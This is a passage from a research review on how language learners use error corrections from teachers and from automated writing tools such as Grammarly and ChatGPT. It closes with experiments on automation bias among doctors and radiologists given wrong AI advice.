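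The experiment had groups of about ten, too few to rule out the effects that other researchers have found. On the last essay, the difference between codes and no feedback was 0.42 in favour of codes, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.35. That range includes a moderate harm and a very large benefit. McGrath argues that the small sample does not explain the result because the effects were mostly trivial or small, but estimates from such small groups are too imprecise to support that argument.

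McGrath's explanation of the difference is still plausible. Students in most other experiments were taking English classes at the time, and learners may retain a correction only if they keep meeting the same form in lessons or conversation. Their uncorrected classmates had lessons too, so lessons alone would not produce a difference between the groups, but they might strengthen the effect of a correction. McGrath also wonders whether paid volunteers, with no grade at stake, read their feedback carefully. Both suggestions matter for people who use writing software on their own.

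### What the meta-analyses count

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into an average effect. The results of meta-analyses on error correction differ greatly, mainly because they include different experiments.

Truscott's 2007 meta-analysis included only studies that tested students' ability to use the language for practical purposes. Russell and Spada (2006) included a wider range of studies. Kang and Han (2015), in *The Efficacy of Written Corrective Feedback in Improving L2 Written Accuracy*, aimed to include studies of written correction that had a comparison group without feedback. Brown, Liu and Norouzian (2023), in *Effectiveness of written corrective feedback in developing L2 accuracy*, started from 52 studies with control groups and found a moderate benefit that lasted. Their row in the table uses the team's working figures, which leave out two of these studies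 because their effects were extremely large.

| Meta-analysis | Studies included | Average effect (*d* or similar) |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Spada | 15, three of which did not measure learning | 1.16 |
| Truscott | 5 that compared corrected and uncorrected students | −0.16 |
| Kang and Han | 21 on written correction | 0.54 |
| Brown and colleagues | 50 with control groups | 0.71 on immediate tests, 0.46 to 0.56 on later ones |

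Truscott also averaged seven studies that measured how much corrected students improved over time, and found a gain of only 0.15.

He has a good explanation for the highest figure in the table. Russell and Spada included three studies of revising or error-spotting, which have very large effects for reasons unrelated to learning. They also recorded an effect as +0.74 when it was actually −0.74, from a study by Fazio in which the corrected pupils did worse. They left out three relevant studies with effects between −0.94 and 0.11.

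His criticism of the moderate averages is harder to assess. Kang and Han excluded two studies in which students had also discussed their writing with a teacher, because they wanted to isolate the effect of correction. Truscott replies that discussing corrections is a normal part of giving them. He makes a similar complaint about Biber, Nekrasova and Horn, who left out studies that compared correction with comments on content. A teacher with an hour to spend on a pile of essays needs to know whether correction is better than the comments they would otherwise write. Studies that compare correction with no feedback test only whether it has any effect, and it could easily have some effect and still be a poor use of the hour.

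Truscott's other main argument is that if correction works, more of it should work better. Yet in the meta-analyses of both written and spoken correction, studies with a single round of feedback found larger effects than studies with many rounds over a longer period. He thinks the short studies found larger effects because they are artificial, and that the long ones show what happens in real classes.

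The studies differed in much more than length, so comparing them does not show what would happen if the same students received more correction. *Written Feedback*, a summary for language teachers by ELT Research Bites, reports that the difference by length in Kang and Han's data was not statistically significant. Truscott's average comes from five studies, all older than the large Dutch experiment, which used realistic writing and still found an effect.

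The working figures from Brown's team suggest that correction is about half as effective under more realistic conditions, so Truscott is right about the direction of the change but not its size. The average effect was 0.70 for correction with a narrow target, such as articles, 0.35 for a somewhat wider range of errors, and 0.34 for correction of every error (95% interval 0.10 to 0.59). Students also gained more when they described pictures (0.63) than when they wrote academic texts (0.37) or narratives and journals (0.38).

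In the same figures, Truscott and Hsu's experiment has an estimated effect of −0.08, but with so few students the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.75 and 0.59. A study of that size would often fail to detect a moderate benefit of correction.

Even the better averages deserve some caution. *Meta-analysis of second language research with complex research designs* criticizes traditional meta-analyses in this field for ignoring the overlap between results from the same study. If a researcher tests two corrected groups against one uncorrected group on three occasions, the six comparisons share many of the same students. Counting them as six separate findings makes the average look more certain than it is.

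### Whether hints or answers teach more

Hints require more thought than answers, and many researchers expected them to teach more for that reason. The evidence does not bear this out.

The best direct comparison is the Dutch experiment, in which only direct corrections produced lasting gains in grammar. In *Comprehensive corrective feedback in foreign language writing*, Bonilla López, Van Steendam and colleagues (2021) summarise an experiment they published in 2018 with learners of English as a foreign language. Direct corrections were better than codes in the long run for both grammatical and other errors. The learners also found direct corrections easier to understand and reported less mental effort. Perhaps some of the effort with codes goes into working out what the teacher meant.

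In a 2010 experiment by Bitchener and Knoch, advanced learners who received a written explanation of the rule kept their gains for ten weeks, while those whose errors the teacher had only circled did not. Reviewers sometimes add this experiment to this side of the argument, but it provides little evidence about supplying the correct form.

McGrath objects that students need time to use hints, and that researchers often gave them only a few minutes. This is a fair criticism of Bitchener and Knoch, whose students did not revise their texts. It does not apply to the Dutch study, whose pupils revised using the codes and still made no lasting gains in grammar. McGrath gave students 15 minutes with each essay and still found no improvement from the hints.

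Some evidence does favour hints over supplied answers. Ferris followed 92 second-language writers through a course in 2006. They corrected most of their errors in subject-verb agreement but kept making them in new essays. They were less successful at correcting other verb errors, yet made fewer of them by the end. Teachers had mostly supplied the answer for agreement errors and used codes as hints for the other verb errors, so Ferris suggested that working out the corrections themselves had helped the students remember them. But the teachers had decided which method to use for which error, and the other verb errors may have been easier to learn from.

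No type of correction is clearly best across all the experiments. Kang and Han found a slightly larger effect for direct feedback, but the difference was not significant. Brown and colleagues found similar effects for all the main types, with working figures of 0.45 for direct corrections, 0.53 for marking the location of errors and 0.48 for codes. Direct corrections with an explanation of the rule had the highest average, at 0.72, but the estimate is uncertain enough that this could be chance. In Sheen's 2007 experiment with 111 intermediate learners, corrections with and without explanations worked equally well at first, but the students who had received explanations also did better on the delayed test.

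These experiments suggest that students learn at least as much from answers as from hints on average, and perhaps more for grammar. This is evidence against the idea that learners gain little from a correction because someone else supplied it. But in most of the experiments, students had time to study their corrections or had to write out a revision, and none tested an answer that a learner could accept without reading.

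### Whether proficiency makes a difference

Cognitive load theory predicts that beginners need answers while advanced learners can manage with hints. To test this, researchers would have to give both kinds of feedback to learners at several levels of proficiency and compare their new writing some weeks later. The experiments above mostly tested learners at one level. The Dutch pupils came from two levels of schooling, which made no significant difference to how much they gained from feedback, but level of schooling is not a direct measure of proficiency.

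It is also unclear whether less proficient learners gain less from correction in general. Truscott argued in 1996 that proficiency could not explain the failure of correction, since the courses he reviewed ranged from beginner to advanced and Hendrickson had found no effect of proficiency in his experiment. Kang and Han, however, found that proficiency made the most difference of all the factors they examined, with larger benefits for more proficient learners and a negative effect for beginners. They concluded that teachers should consider whether a learner is ready for a correction, which is close to Truscott's own theory. But the result for beginners came from a single study, as ELT Research Bites points out.

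Newer figures don't support the idea that correction harms beginners. In the working results of Brown's team, the average effect was 0.98 for beginners and between 0.5 and 0.6 for intermediate and advanced learners. But only three studies covered beginners, and the interval for their average runs from −0.49 to 2.42. The proficiency labels are also unreliable, because two people who independently classified the learners in a sample of six studies agreed only weakly on proficiency, although they agreed perfectly on several other features.

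The evidence is slightly better for aptitude, meaning how readily someone learns a language, whatever level they have reached. Sheen tested how well the 111 learners could analyse language, and found that those with higher scores gained more from corrections. If the same is true of AI feedback, it will help some beginners more than others.

### What carries over to AI feedback

A draft revised with a chatbot is no better evidence of learning than the revisions by Truscott and Hsu's students were. Chatbots usually comment on everything, so the average effect of 0.34 for comprehensive correction is a better guide to the likely size of any benefit than the much larger effects for articles.

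The finding that answers teach as much as hints is encouraging for tools that supply answers by default, but it may depend on what learners do with the answers. In 2003 Jean Chandler marked the errors of two groups of students over five essays. The 15 students who had to correct their errors made significantly fewer by the fifth essay, and the 16 who did not have to showed no significant change. This seems to warn against accepting corrections passively, though the students who revised also received direct corrections afterwards. Brown's team also found no sign that studies requiring revision had larger effects than the few that did not. Researchers have not yet shown how much learners must do with a correction to learn from it.

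Many teachers mark every error, but Ferris advises them to pick a few that matter and that the student could learn to avoid. In a 2009 experiment by Sheen, Wright and Moldawa, students whose teachers corrected only articles ("a" and "the") improved more in their use of articles than students who received corrections on five kinds of error. Ellis and colleagues found no such difference. A chatbot can be equally selective if asked, but the writer has to know which errors to ask about. A teacher who has read a student's last three essays already knows that a missing article in the fourth is a habit, and may remember explaining the rule the week before.

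The amount of feedback also differs greatly. Most of these students received corrections on a handful of texts at most, usually days after writing them. Someone who uses AI every day may see more corrections in a week than Truscott and Hsu's students saw in their whole experiment, and can see each one seconds after making the error. Frequent correction might give learners the repetition they need or lead them to stop paying attention. The weaker effects in longer studies are a reason to worry about the latter, but no one in those studies received nearly this much feedback.

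Truscott argued against grammar correction partly because it takes hours that teachers could spend responding to students' ideas. Software doesn't take up those hours. For a writer who would otherwise get no feedback, AI correction should be compared with no correction, and the evidence that correction is better than none is fairly good. But if a school replaces a teacher's comments with a chatbot's, Truscott's question about what students lose in exchange applies again.

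These experiments cannot show whether a learner would recognise a bad correction. Researchers and teachers supplied corrections that they believed were right, and the students had little reason to doubt them, so it was sensible to accept every one.

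## Observations of language learners using automated feedback

Writing software regularly makes mistakes, and students often use it without a teacher to check its corrections. Researchers who watch students revise can therefore see how they respond to wrong corrections, which the experiments on teachers' feedback could not show. Most of these studies are small, and many involve grammar checkers that predate ChatGPT.

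### Corrections and hints from Write & Improve

In the most detailed study, Liu and Yu tracked students' eye movements. The 24 students were English majors aged 18 to 20 at a university in southwest China, and the software rated their writing between B1 and C1. Each student wrote two essays describing charts, then spent 30 minutes revising each one with Write & Improve, without a dictionary or phone. Straight afterwards, they watched a replay of their eye movements and explained what they had been thinking, a method called stimulated recall.

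Two raters judged whether each of the tool's corrections, flagged words and shaded sentences was accurate, and whether each revision improved the text.

| Feedback | Times given | Accurate | Students acted on it | Revisions that improved the text | Acted on when accurate | Acted on when inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction supplied | 150 | 83% | 92% | 80% | 94% | 81% |
| Word flagged | 109 | 55% | 73% | 40% | 75% | 64% |
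| Sentence shaded | 438 | 94% | 72% | 39% | 72% | 69% |

The students acted on 92% of the ready-made corrections and about 72% of the hints. This fits the prediction that writers accept corrections more often than hints, although only the difference between corrections and shaded sentences was statistically significant. Revisions based on a ready-made correction were also twice as likely to succeed, though the errors the software could correct may have been easier to fix.

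None of these students was a beginner, yet fewer than half of their revisions in response to hints improved the text. One student revised a shaded sentence 14 times, blamed "my poor English ability" and asked the researcher what was wrong with it. Still, the students strongly preferred the shading because it made them look for their own mistakes. They said that Pigai, which they had used before, had spoon-fed them. The study didn't test the students on a new text, so it can't show whether the extra effort taught them anything.

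### What the students did with wrong feedback

The students acted on 81% of Write & Improve's inaccurate corrections and 94% of its accurate ones. This difference was not statistically significant, so the students may not have been able to tell good corrections from bad.

But there were only 25 inaccurate corrections in the study. Sixteen students received them, usually one or two each, and different decisions on just three corrections would have moved the figure by about 12 points. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed an ability to spot mistakes in the feedback. Liu and Yu also cite an earlier study of students using Grammarly, which found that students accepted accurate feedback more often than inaccurate feedback.

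When students revised their text based on inaccurate corrections, about 40% of the revisions still improved it, so some of these corrections probably drew attention to a real problem.

The results for flagged words are more worrying. Only 55% of these flags were accurate, compared with 94% of the sentence shading, but students acted on both at almost the same rate. They had no way of knowing how accurate each was, and an hour with a new tool is too short to learn how much to trust each part of it.

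Write & Improve wrongly flagged the phrase "according to", which both raters considered acceptable. The students had good reason to doubt the flag, since their teachers had never marked the phrase wrong when they used it before. They kept going back to it and told the interviewer they were unsure about it. All but two students changed the phrase anyway, though Liu and Yu don't say how many essays the flag appeared in. Some altered the spelling and others substituted "based on" or "as shown in", but none of the changes improved the text. One student chose "based on" because they felt more confident about that phrase, but admitted they had "no idea" whether the two differed.

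The software had flagged text without suggesting a correction, so these students could not have simply accepted a suggestion. They thought about the flag and doubted it, but still deferred to it and accepted that something was wrong. A long reading time is therefore poor evidence of good judgement. Students spent an average of 29 seconds on inaccurate flags and 19 seconds on accurate ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

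The conditions probably encouraged the students to defer to the feedback. They had half an hour and no dictionary, and each flag disappeared when they changed the text. At home, a student could have searched for "according to" and found thousands of examples.

### Why students ignored older tools

Before tools such as Grammarly became common, researchers more often complained that students ignored automated feedback. In *Student engagement with teacher and automated feedback on L2 writing*, Zhang and Hyland (2018) describe one study in which more than two thirds of students never wrote a second draft after receiving such feedback, and another in which students spent an average of six minutes revising each draft.

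Uptake varied greatly between tools. In the studies that Liu and Yu review, students acted on 12% and 24% of feedback from Pigai, compared with about 50% from My Access and between 50% and 73% from Criterion, both American tools. Pigai's figures may be low partly because it suggests synonyms and remarks on common phrases even where the student has made no error, and students can reasonably ignore such comments.

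Some students ignored feedback after evaluating it. For the doctoral thesis *Evaluating the Use of Automated Writing Evaluation Programs*, Hibert Santana (2021) recorded 11 postgraduates thinking aloud over four sessions as they revised their writing in English, their second language. The students compared the software's suggestions with what they had learned from teachers, English classes and academic texts, and rejected many of the suggestions.

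These uptake figures are a poor guide to what students do now. In the study with the lowest Pigai uptake, only about half of the tool's corrections were accurate, compared with 85% in a later study of Grammarly. A student who rejects half the suggestions of an unreliable tool may accept nearly all of those from a better one, and would often be right to do so.

### Whether proficiency, trust or digital literacy explains deference

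Case studies describe some students who accept whatever the software suggests and others who question it. Researchers disagree about what makes the difference.

In *Student engagement with automated written corrective feedback (AWCF) provided by Grammarly*, Koltovskaia (2020) recorded the screens of two college students as they revised essays in their second language, then interviewed them about the recordings. One accepted Grammarly's suggestions blindly. The other questioned them but did little to check whether they were right. Liu and Yu attribute this difference to proficiency. They say the weaker student felt overwhelmed and accepted suggestions by default, while the stronger one drew on knowledge of English and searched the internet. Both students made moderate changes to their drafts, so a researcher who saw only the drafts might not have known which student had deferred.

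*Comparing individual vs. collaborative processing of ChatGPT-generated feedback* (Yan, 2024) cites Koltovskaia's study of two students as a reason for recruiting only students above roughly B1 for an experiment with 117 learners. If Koltovskaia's weaker student was typical, that rule excludes the writers most likely to defer to the feedback.

A comparison of two students can't establish that proficiency affects whether students defer to feedback. If half of all students accepted suggestions blindly, whatever their level, a researcher who picked one weaker and one stronger student would still find a quarter of the time that only the weaker one deferred.

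The way researchers choose their cases can also create a pattern. In the 2018 study, Zhang and Hyland followed two Chinese students for a semester. Flora, who had a score of 7.5 out of 9 on the IELTS English test, resubmitted her essay to Pigai 13 times. David, who had 5.5, resubmitted once. Zhang and Hyland chose Flora partly because they had seen her work actively with feedback the semester before, so the difference may not show that proficient students make more use of feedback.

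Flora and David also differ in engagement, which most of these researchers define as the time, thought and feeling that a student puts into using feedback. Low engagement isn't the same as deference, since a student who accepts every suggestion in two minutes and a student who ignores them all both have it. David did little with Pigai's feedback, but that doesn't mean he trusted it too much.

The evidence against an effect of proficiency has the same problem. Afifi, Rahimi and Wilson (2023), in *Student engagement with teacher and automated written corrective feedback on L2 writing*, studied four Iranian students on an academic writing course and found no clear or consistent link between writing proficiency and engagement with feedback. They thought that students' beliefs about feedback and its source mattered. But only two students used software, a Google Docs add-on called Writing Mentor,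 and the other two got feedback from their teacher. One software user worked hard with the feedback and the other was reluctant to respond to it. Both were fairly weak writers, one rated "limited" and the other "modest", so the study could hardly have detected an effect of proficiency.

Ranalli (2021), in *L2 student engagement with automated feedback on writing*, asked six Mandarin speakers from different levels of university writing courses why they had accepted, changed or ignored Grammarly's suggestions on a text for one of their classes. The students treated Grammarly as a proofreader and showed little interest in learning from it, perhaps because most of its feedback supplied the correction. Trust in Grammarly explained the differences between the students better than proficiency did.

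However, trust and proficiency are hard to separate. A student who knows English well will catch more of Grammarly's mistakes and may trust it less as a result, so proficiency could still affect deference through trust. Six students are too few to show whether people with the same proficiency but different levels of trust behave differently.

*The role of digital literacy in student engagement with automated writing evaluation* (Zhang and Hyland, 2024) offers a third explanation. Seven Chinese students had eight weeks to write and revise a 500-word review of a BBC documentary. The review counted for 40% of their course grade, and they submitted drafts to Pigai as often as they liked.

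The feedback software Pigai marked "dim sum" as non-standard English in an essay by a student called Jing. She remembered seeing the term on the BBC and CNN, and remembered that Pigai had once flagged "kimchi" too. She looked for information about the software's database, couldn't find out when the company had last updated it, and kept "dim sum". But she accepted Pigai's corrections to her spacing and punctuation, which her teachers had never mentioned, and looked up the rules.

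Another student, Wen, had taken "sous-chef" from the documentary. When Pigai marked it wrong, he wondered whether a French word was inappropriate in English, consulted a dictionary and changed it to "deputy chef". The flag disappeared and he moved on. "I think it is important to correct all the errors and improve my grade," he told the interviewer.

Zhang and Hyland attribute the difference to digital literacy, which includes knowing what software can and can't do and being able to evaluate information from it. They found it in three of the seven students, whose English levels differed, and suggest that it may be the most important factor in whether automated feedback succeeds.

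The examples are convincing, but the explanation is partly circular. Zhang and Hyland judged students' digital literacy by how the students handled Pigai's feedback, then used that judgment to explain the same behavior. Testing digital literacy separately beforehand would avoid this. Wen also did not simply obey the software. He consulted a dictionary before changing "sous-chef", and he ignored Pigai's comments on punctuation because no teacher had ever graded him on it. Both decisions make sense for a student who cares mainly about his grade.

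These five case studies offer compatible explanations, but they include only 19 students who used software. Knowledge of English gives a writer a reason to doubt a suggestion. Whether the writer then rejects the suggestion depends partly on how much they trust the software, and knowing how to check it can resolve the doubt. Jing knew that English speakers said "dim sum", had seen Pigai make a similar mistake, and had eight weeks to investigate, whereas the students who changed "according to" had only their doubts.

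The largest comparison of proficiency levels supports Koltovskaia's account. Tahir, Jahrir and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Role of AI-Powered Writing Assistants in Enhancing Critical Thinking*, followed 100 Indonesian university students who used Grammarly, ChatGPT and Turnitin over eight weeks. They report that the 40 students at B1 often accepted suggestions without much thought, while the 25 at C1 questioned them. This conclusion rests largely on interviews, surveys and written reflections, so the C1 students may just have been better at explaining their decisions. We also don't know which suggestions were sound, so we can't tell whether the B1 students would have done better to question more of them.

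### Asking students why they accepted a suggestion

Fujieda (2026), in *Human Judgment in AI-Supported Writing*, points out that a record of accepted suggestions looks the same whether a student compared the new wording with what they meant or accepted it because it sounded fluent. Students may also revise for reasons unrelated to quality. Fujieda describes research by Sun in which students who feared that their teachers would detect AI-generated text spent their effort changing its surface wording instead of developing their ideas.

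Researchers have several ways to find out more, but each has drawbacks. Eye-tracking measures how long someone looks at a suggestion, but a long look may mean careful evaluation or confusion. Thinking aloud captures reasons as they occur. However, students who have to keep talking may consider suggestions they would normally accept in a second, and those who click "accept" out of habit have little to talk about.

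Stimulated recall does not interfere with the revision itself, but students may make up reasons afterwards. Liu and Yu asked their students whether they understood the rule behind each piece of feedback, and some may have worked it out only when asked. The students also knew that a researcher was following their eye movements on another screen, which probably made them more careful than usual.

Students' accounts of what they have learned are even less reliable. Those in Liu and Yu's study said the flags had made them more careful about word choice. One now looked up words they had treated as interchangeable, which sounds useful. But nearly half of the flags were wrong, and a student who learned from the flag on "according to" would have learned to avoid a good phrase.

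Fujieda suggests that students write a first draft with little or no help, then use AI and note briefly why they accepted, changed or rejected each major suggestion. The notes would record students' reasons around the time they decide, though having to give a reason may itself make them less deferential. The notes also would not show whether the students had decided correctly.

Small studies that use these methods can still show that something happens and how. Jing's case proves that an L2 writer can overrule software for good reasons, and Wen's shows how concern about grades can lead to a needless change. We can't infer from either case how many students behave that way.

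### How students responded to ChatGPT's comments

Studies of chatbots have involved somewhat larger groups. For *L2 students' barriers in engaging with form and content-focused AI-generated feedback*, Ziqi, Xinhua and colleagues (2026) asked 45 computer science students in Macao to write, without help, a 250-word essay on whether AI could replace human workers. In April 2023, the students gave their essays to ChatGPT with two prompts the researchers had written, one for corrections and one for suggestions based on a marking scheme. They then copied each comment into a table and wrote down how they had responded.

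| Subject of comment | Comments | Accepted | Disputed | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 135 | 68% | 16% | 16% |
| Content | 222 | 59% | 26% | 16% |
| All | 357 | 62% | 22% | 16% |

These students disputed 22% of ChatGPT's comments and ignored another 16%. When it advised one student to avoid technical terms and jargon, the student replied that the essay contained none. Another student had begun a paragraph with a sentence about the disadvantages of technology, and ChatGPT suggested the same sentence.

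Students were more willing to argue about content than about language. They had already discussed AI and jobs in an ethics course, so many probably felt more sure of the subject than of their English. This would fit the idea that expertise protects people only from mistakes in their own field. But ChatGPT's comments on content may also have been worse than its comments on language. The most common complaint about the usefulness of the content comments was that ChatGPT had misunderstood what the writer meant, which a writer can judge at any level of English.

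The study provides little evidence about the effect of proficiency. Ziqi and colleagues adjusted for students' writing proficiency when they compared comments on language with comments on content, but did not report whether weaker writers disputed fewer comments. All of the students also had at least a B1 level, which the university required for entry.

The researchers also did not judge which comments were right, so a student who disputed a comment may have caught a mistake or dismissed good advice. Some students had reasons unrelated to accuracy for not following a comment. One agreed with a suggestion to add detail but had no room left in the word count, and another did not understand which verb ChatGPT was suggesting to replace.

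The students probably argued with ChatGPT more than they would have at home, because the researchers had told them they could challenge it and they had to respond to each comment separately instead of accepting a whole list at once. They also used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Its comments were often vague, such as reminders to proofread or vary sentence structure, and students complained that it didn't identify the sentences that needed work. Students have fewer reasons to object to comments from newer models, so they may also miss the remaining mistakes more easily.

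Other studies of chatbots also find that students accept most of the feedback. *Exploring Second Language Writers Engagement with ChatGPT Feedback* reports on 25 students in Türkiye, all at B1 level, who accepted most of ChatGPT's comments on content and language but had mixed responses to those on organisation. As in Macao, they were most likely to accept comments on language. Liang (2026), in *Student Engagement with ChatGPT and Teacher Feedback in L2 Writing*, gave 46 English majors feedback from ChatGPT on one essay and from a teacher on another, and the students found both acceptable. Neither result shows that the students were deferring to ChatGPT.

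Students may reject a good deal of feedback because acting on it takes effort. *Unpacking the rejection of L2 students* (2026) found that students who rejected ChatGPT's comments on language did so largely because they expected the changes to take a lot of work. In the Macao study, some students also refused to correct every instance of an error that ChatGPT kept pointing out.

If students often do whatever takes least effort, their response will depend on the form of the feedback. Accepting a click-to-fix correction is easier than thinking about it, and ignoring a comment such as "clarify your points" is easier than acting on it. This could explain why researchers worried both that students neglected Pigai and that they accepted Grammarly's corrections too readily. It would also mean that researchers can't infer good judgement from a high rejection rate or deference from a high acceptance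 rate.

### When a chatbot wrongly approves of a draft

Advanced learners can defer to a chatbot even when they leave their text unchanged. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Distributed agency in AI-assisted L2 writing*, followed 13 English majors in Taiwan, all at B2 or C1, through a year-long writing course. One of them, Esther, asked ChatGPT whether her introduction followed the CARS model, a standard pattern for introducing research. ChatGPT said that it did and gave a supporting analysis, but her teacher told her that it did not.

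A study that counted accepted suggestions would have missed this mistake, because there was no suggestion to accept. Grammar checkers can also mislead writers by leaving an error unmarked, but they don't write a paragraph explaining why the text is right. Esther's good English did little to help her notice the mistake, because the question was about academic conventions. The example comes from her own reflections, and she knew about the mistake only because a teacher had also read the introduction.

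### Comparing a draft with an AI-written text

Some teachers avoid lists of suggestions. In *Adopting ChatGPT as a writing buddy in the advanced L2 writing class*, 22 advanced learners of German summarised popular science articles, compared their summaries with ChatGPT's, and revised their own where they thought it necessary. This method gives students no corrections to accept, so they have to find the differences themselves and decide which version is better.

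In *Collaborative writing based on generative AI models*, the same team (Michel, Bazhutkina and colleagues, 2025) then analysed what learners of German discussed as they revised together using AI-written texts. Fujieda reports that the comparison can prompt students to discuss language, content, organisation and what the task requires. Working in pairs gives researchers a more natural record of students' reasons than thinking aloud does, because partners have to explain their choices anyway. But a student who has to persuade a partner may examine an AI-written sentence more critically than one who is revising alone.

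## Experiments that give experts and novices wrong advice

Students revising an essay rarely see enough wrong corrections for a researcher to measure how well they spot them. Liu and Yu had only 25 to analyse. Researchers in medicine and defence avoid this problem by deciding beforehand which advice will be wrong. Participants judge a series of cases with known answers, such as breast scans or pictures of aircraft, and see a computer's advice on each one. The researchers then compare people with different amounts of experience. Some researchers also ask participants for their own answer before showing the advice.

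### Family doctors and prescribing software

Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt published a review of automation bias in 2012. Goddard's *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012) describes the review in detail and reports an experiment on family doctors.

The review pooled four medical studies. Clinicians made the wrong decision 54% of the time with wrong advice and 42% of the time with no advice. Wrong advice raised the risk of an error by an estimated 26% (95% interval 11% to 44%), but most of the errors would have happened anyway. A stricter measure counts only cases in which someone switched from a right answer to a wrong one after consulting the software. In four other studies, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases.

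People new to a task tended to follow wrong advice more often, but in one study they also improved the most with the software's help. Experience with a particular system, however, could make people check it less.

In the experiment, 26 family doctors in Britain chose a prescription for each of 20 imaginary patients, saw a computer's advice, and chose again. The advice was right 70% of the time. The doctors changed 68 wrong answers to right ones and 27 right answers to wrong ones, so their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%.

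Goddard calculates that the doctors followed wrong advice in 27 of 156 cases, or 17.3%. This understates the problem, because the 156 cases include some where the doctor's first answer was already wrong. If first answers were equally accurate before right and wrong advice, about 79 of the 156 cases began with a right answer, and the doctors abandoned about 34% of these. On the same assumption, they corrected about 38% of their wrong answers when the advice was right. The similar rates suggest that the doctors could barely tell good advice from bad. They still did better with the software than without it, because most of its advice was right.

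Doctors with fewer years of practice changed their answers more often. They also made more changes from right to wrong, but that difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), and Goddard had calculated that the experiment needed at least 72 participants. Years of practice also had no significant relationship with accuracy on these cases, so there is little sign that the more experienced doctors were better at the task.

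### Radiologists reading mammograms

The clearest comparison of experts and novices comes from breast screening. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

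| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the AI was right, the inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all got about 80% of the ratings right. A hospital that tested its staff only with reliable suggestions would have concluded that experience hardly mattered. When the AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got over half the cases wrong. They averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*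 (2023). The moderately experienced radiologists did only slightly better than the inexperienced ones.

We can also roughly estimate discrimination from these figures by assuming that every wrong rating in the last column of percentages matched the AI's wrong suggestion. On that assumption, the inexperienced radiologists agreed with 80% of both the right and the wrong suggestions, so their discrimination was about zero. It was 6 points for the moderately experienced group and 28 points for the very experienced group. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because some wrong ratings may not have matched the suggestion.

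The loss in the table is the difference between accuracy with right advice and accuracy with wrong advice, so it does not show how much worse wrong advice is than no advice. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist would rate half of these mammograms correctly without advice. Right advice would then raise accuracy by about 30 points, and wrong advice would lower it by about 30. If the radiologist would rate 70% correctly without advice, right advice would add only about 10 points, and wrong advice would take away about 50.

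Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the other two groups to follow a suggestion that made a scan look more worrying than it was. Perhaps they were afraid of missing a cancer. A student who changes a correct phrase because software flagged it may be similarly cautious.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the percentages directly to hospitals because the AI was simulated. The AI's suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the later cases, and radiologists who used such a system every day would probably notice that it was unreliable.

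### False alarms and missed problems

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers at three levels of experience examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature of an artery as a possible aneurysm, a dangerous bulge.

| Readers | Rated these scans unremarkable without AI | Rated them unremarkable with AI |
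|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without AI, the beginners judged these scans as well as the experts did. They did much worse than the experts only when the AI disagreed with them. So a novice can have the right answer and still lack the knowledge or confidence to defend it, like the students who doubted Write & Improve's flag on "according to" but changed the phrase anyway. But the study had only nine readers in total, so one or two suggestible people could have produced much of the difference.

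Experts may catch an AI system's false alarms more easily than its misses, because a false alarm shows them where to look. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment in which readers detected a median of 39% of cancers when the AI had missed them, down from 71%. The readers also spent less time looking at these cancers.

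### When experts gain less or lose more

The mammography results suggest that experts are simply safer users of AI, but other experiments complicate this.

In 2020, Philipp Tschandl and colleagues asked doctors to diagnose skin lesions from pictures, with and without AI. Good advice helped the least experienced doctors most, as the theory of rational advice-taking predicts. When the researchers made the AI faulty, it misled doctors at every level, including experts. Whether an AI system narrows the gap between novices and experts therefore depends on how often it is right.

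In 2013, Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 50 professionals had read 180 mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The original researchers had found no significant effect on average. The new analysis found that with the software, the 44 less able readers' detection rate for the easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the six best readers' rate for the hardest cancers fell by 14.5 points (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7).

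The software had marked most of the easier cancers. One possible explanation is that the best readers usually found the harder cancers by searching carefully, and searched less when the software had marked nothing. But the analysis was exploratory, and six readers are very few. The result is better evidence that an average can hide opposite effects than that software generally harms experts.

Experts can also do worse by ignoring good advice. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues compared lay people with national security professionals, who made forecasts regularly. The professionals gave less weight to an algorithm's advice, which made their estimates less accurate. A skilled editor who dismisses every suggestion from a chatbot could likewise leave in errors that a beginner would have removed.

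### Under-reliance among 330 clinicians

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), looked for both kinds of mistake in four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. In each study, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's support, and then gave a final diagnosis.

The researchers calculated two ratios. The over-reliance ratio is the odds that a clinician gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, divided by the odds that the clinician kept the correct answer. The under-reliance ratio is the odds that a clinician kept a wrong answer despite correct advice, divided by the odds that the clinician accepted the correction. A ratio above 1 means the mistake was more common than the right decision.

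| Study | Over-reliance ratio | Under-reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| X-rays of the spine | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Heart traces (ECGs) | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| MRI scans | 0.02 | 6.94 |
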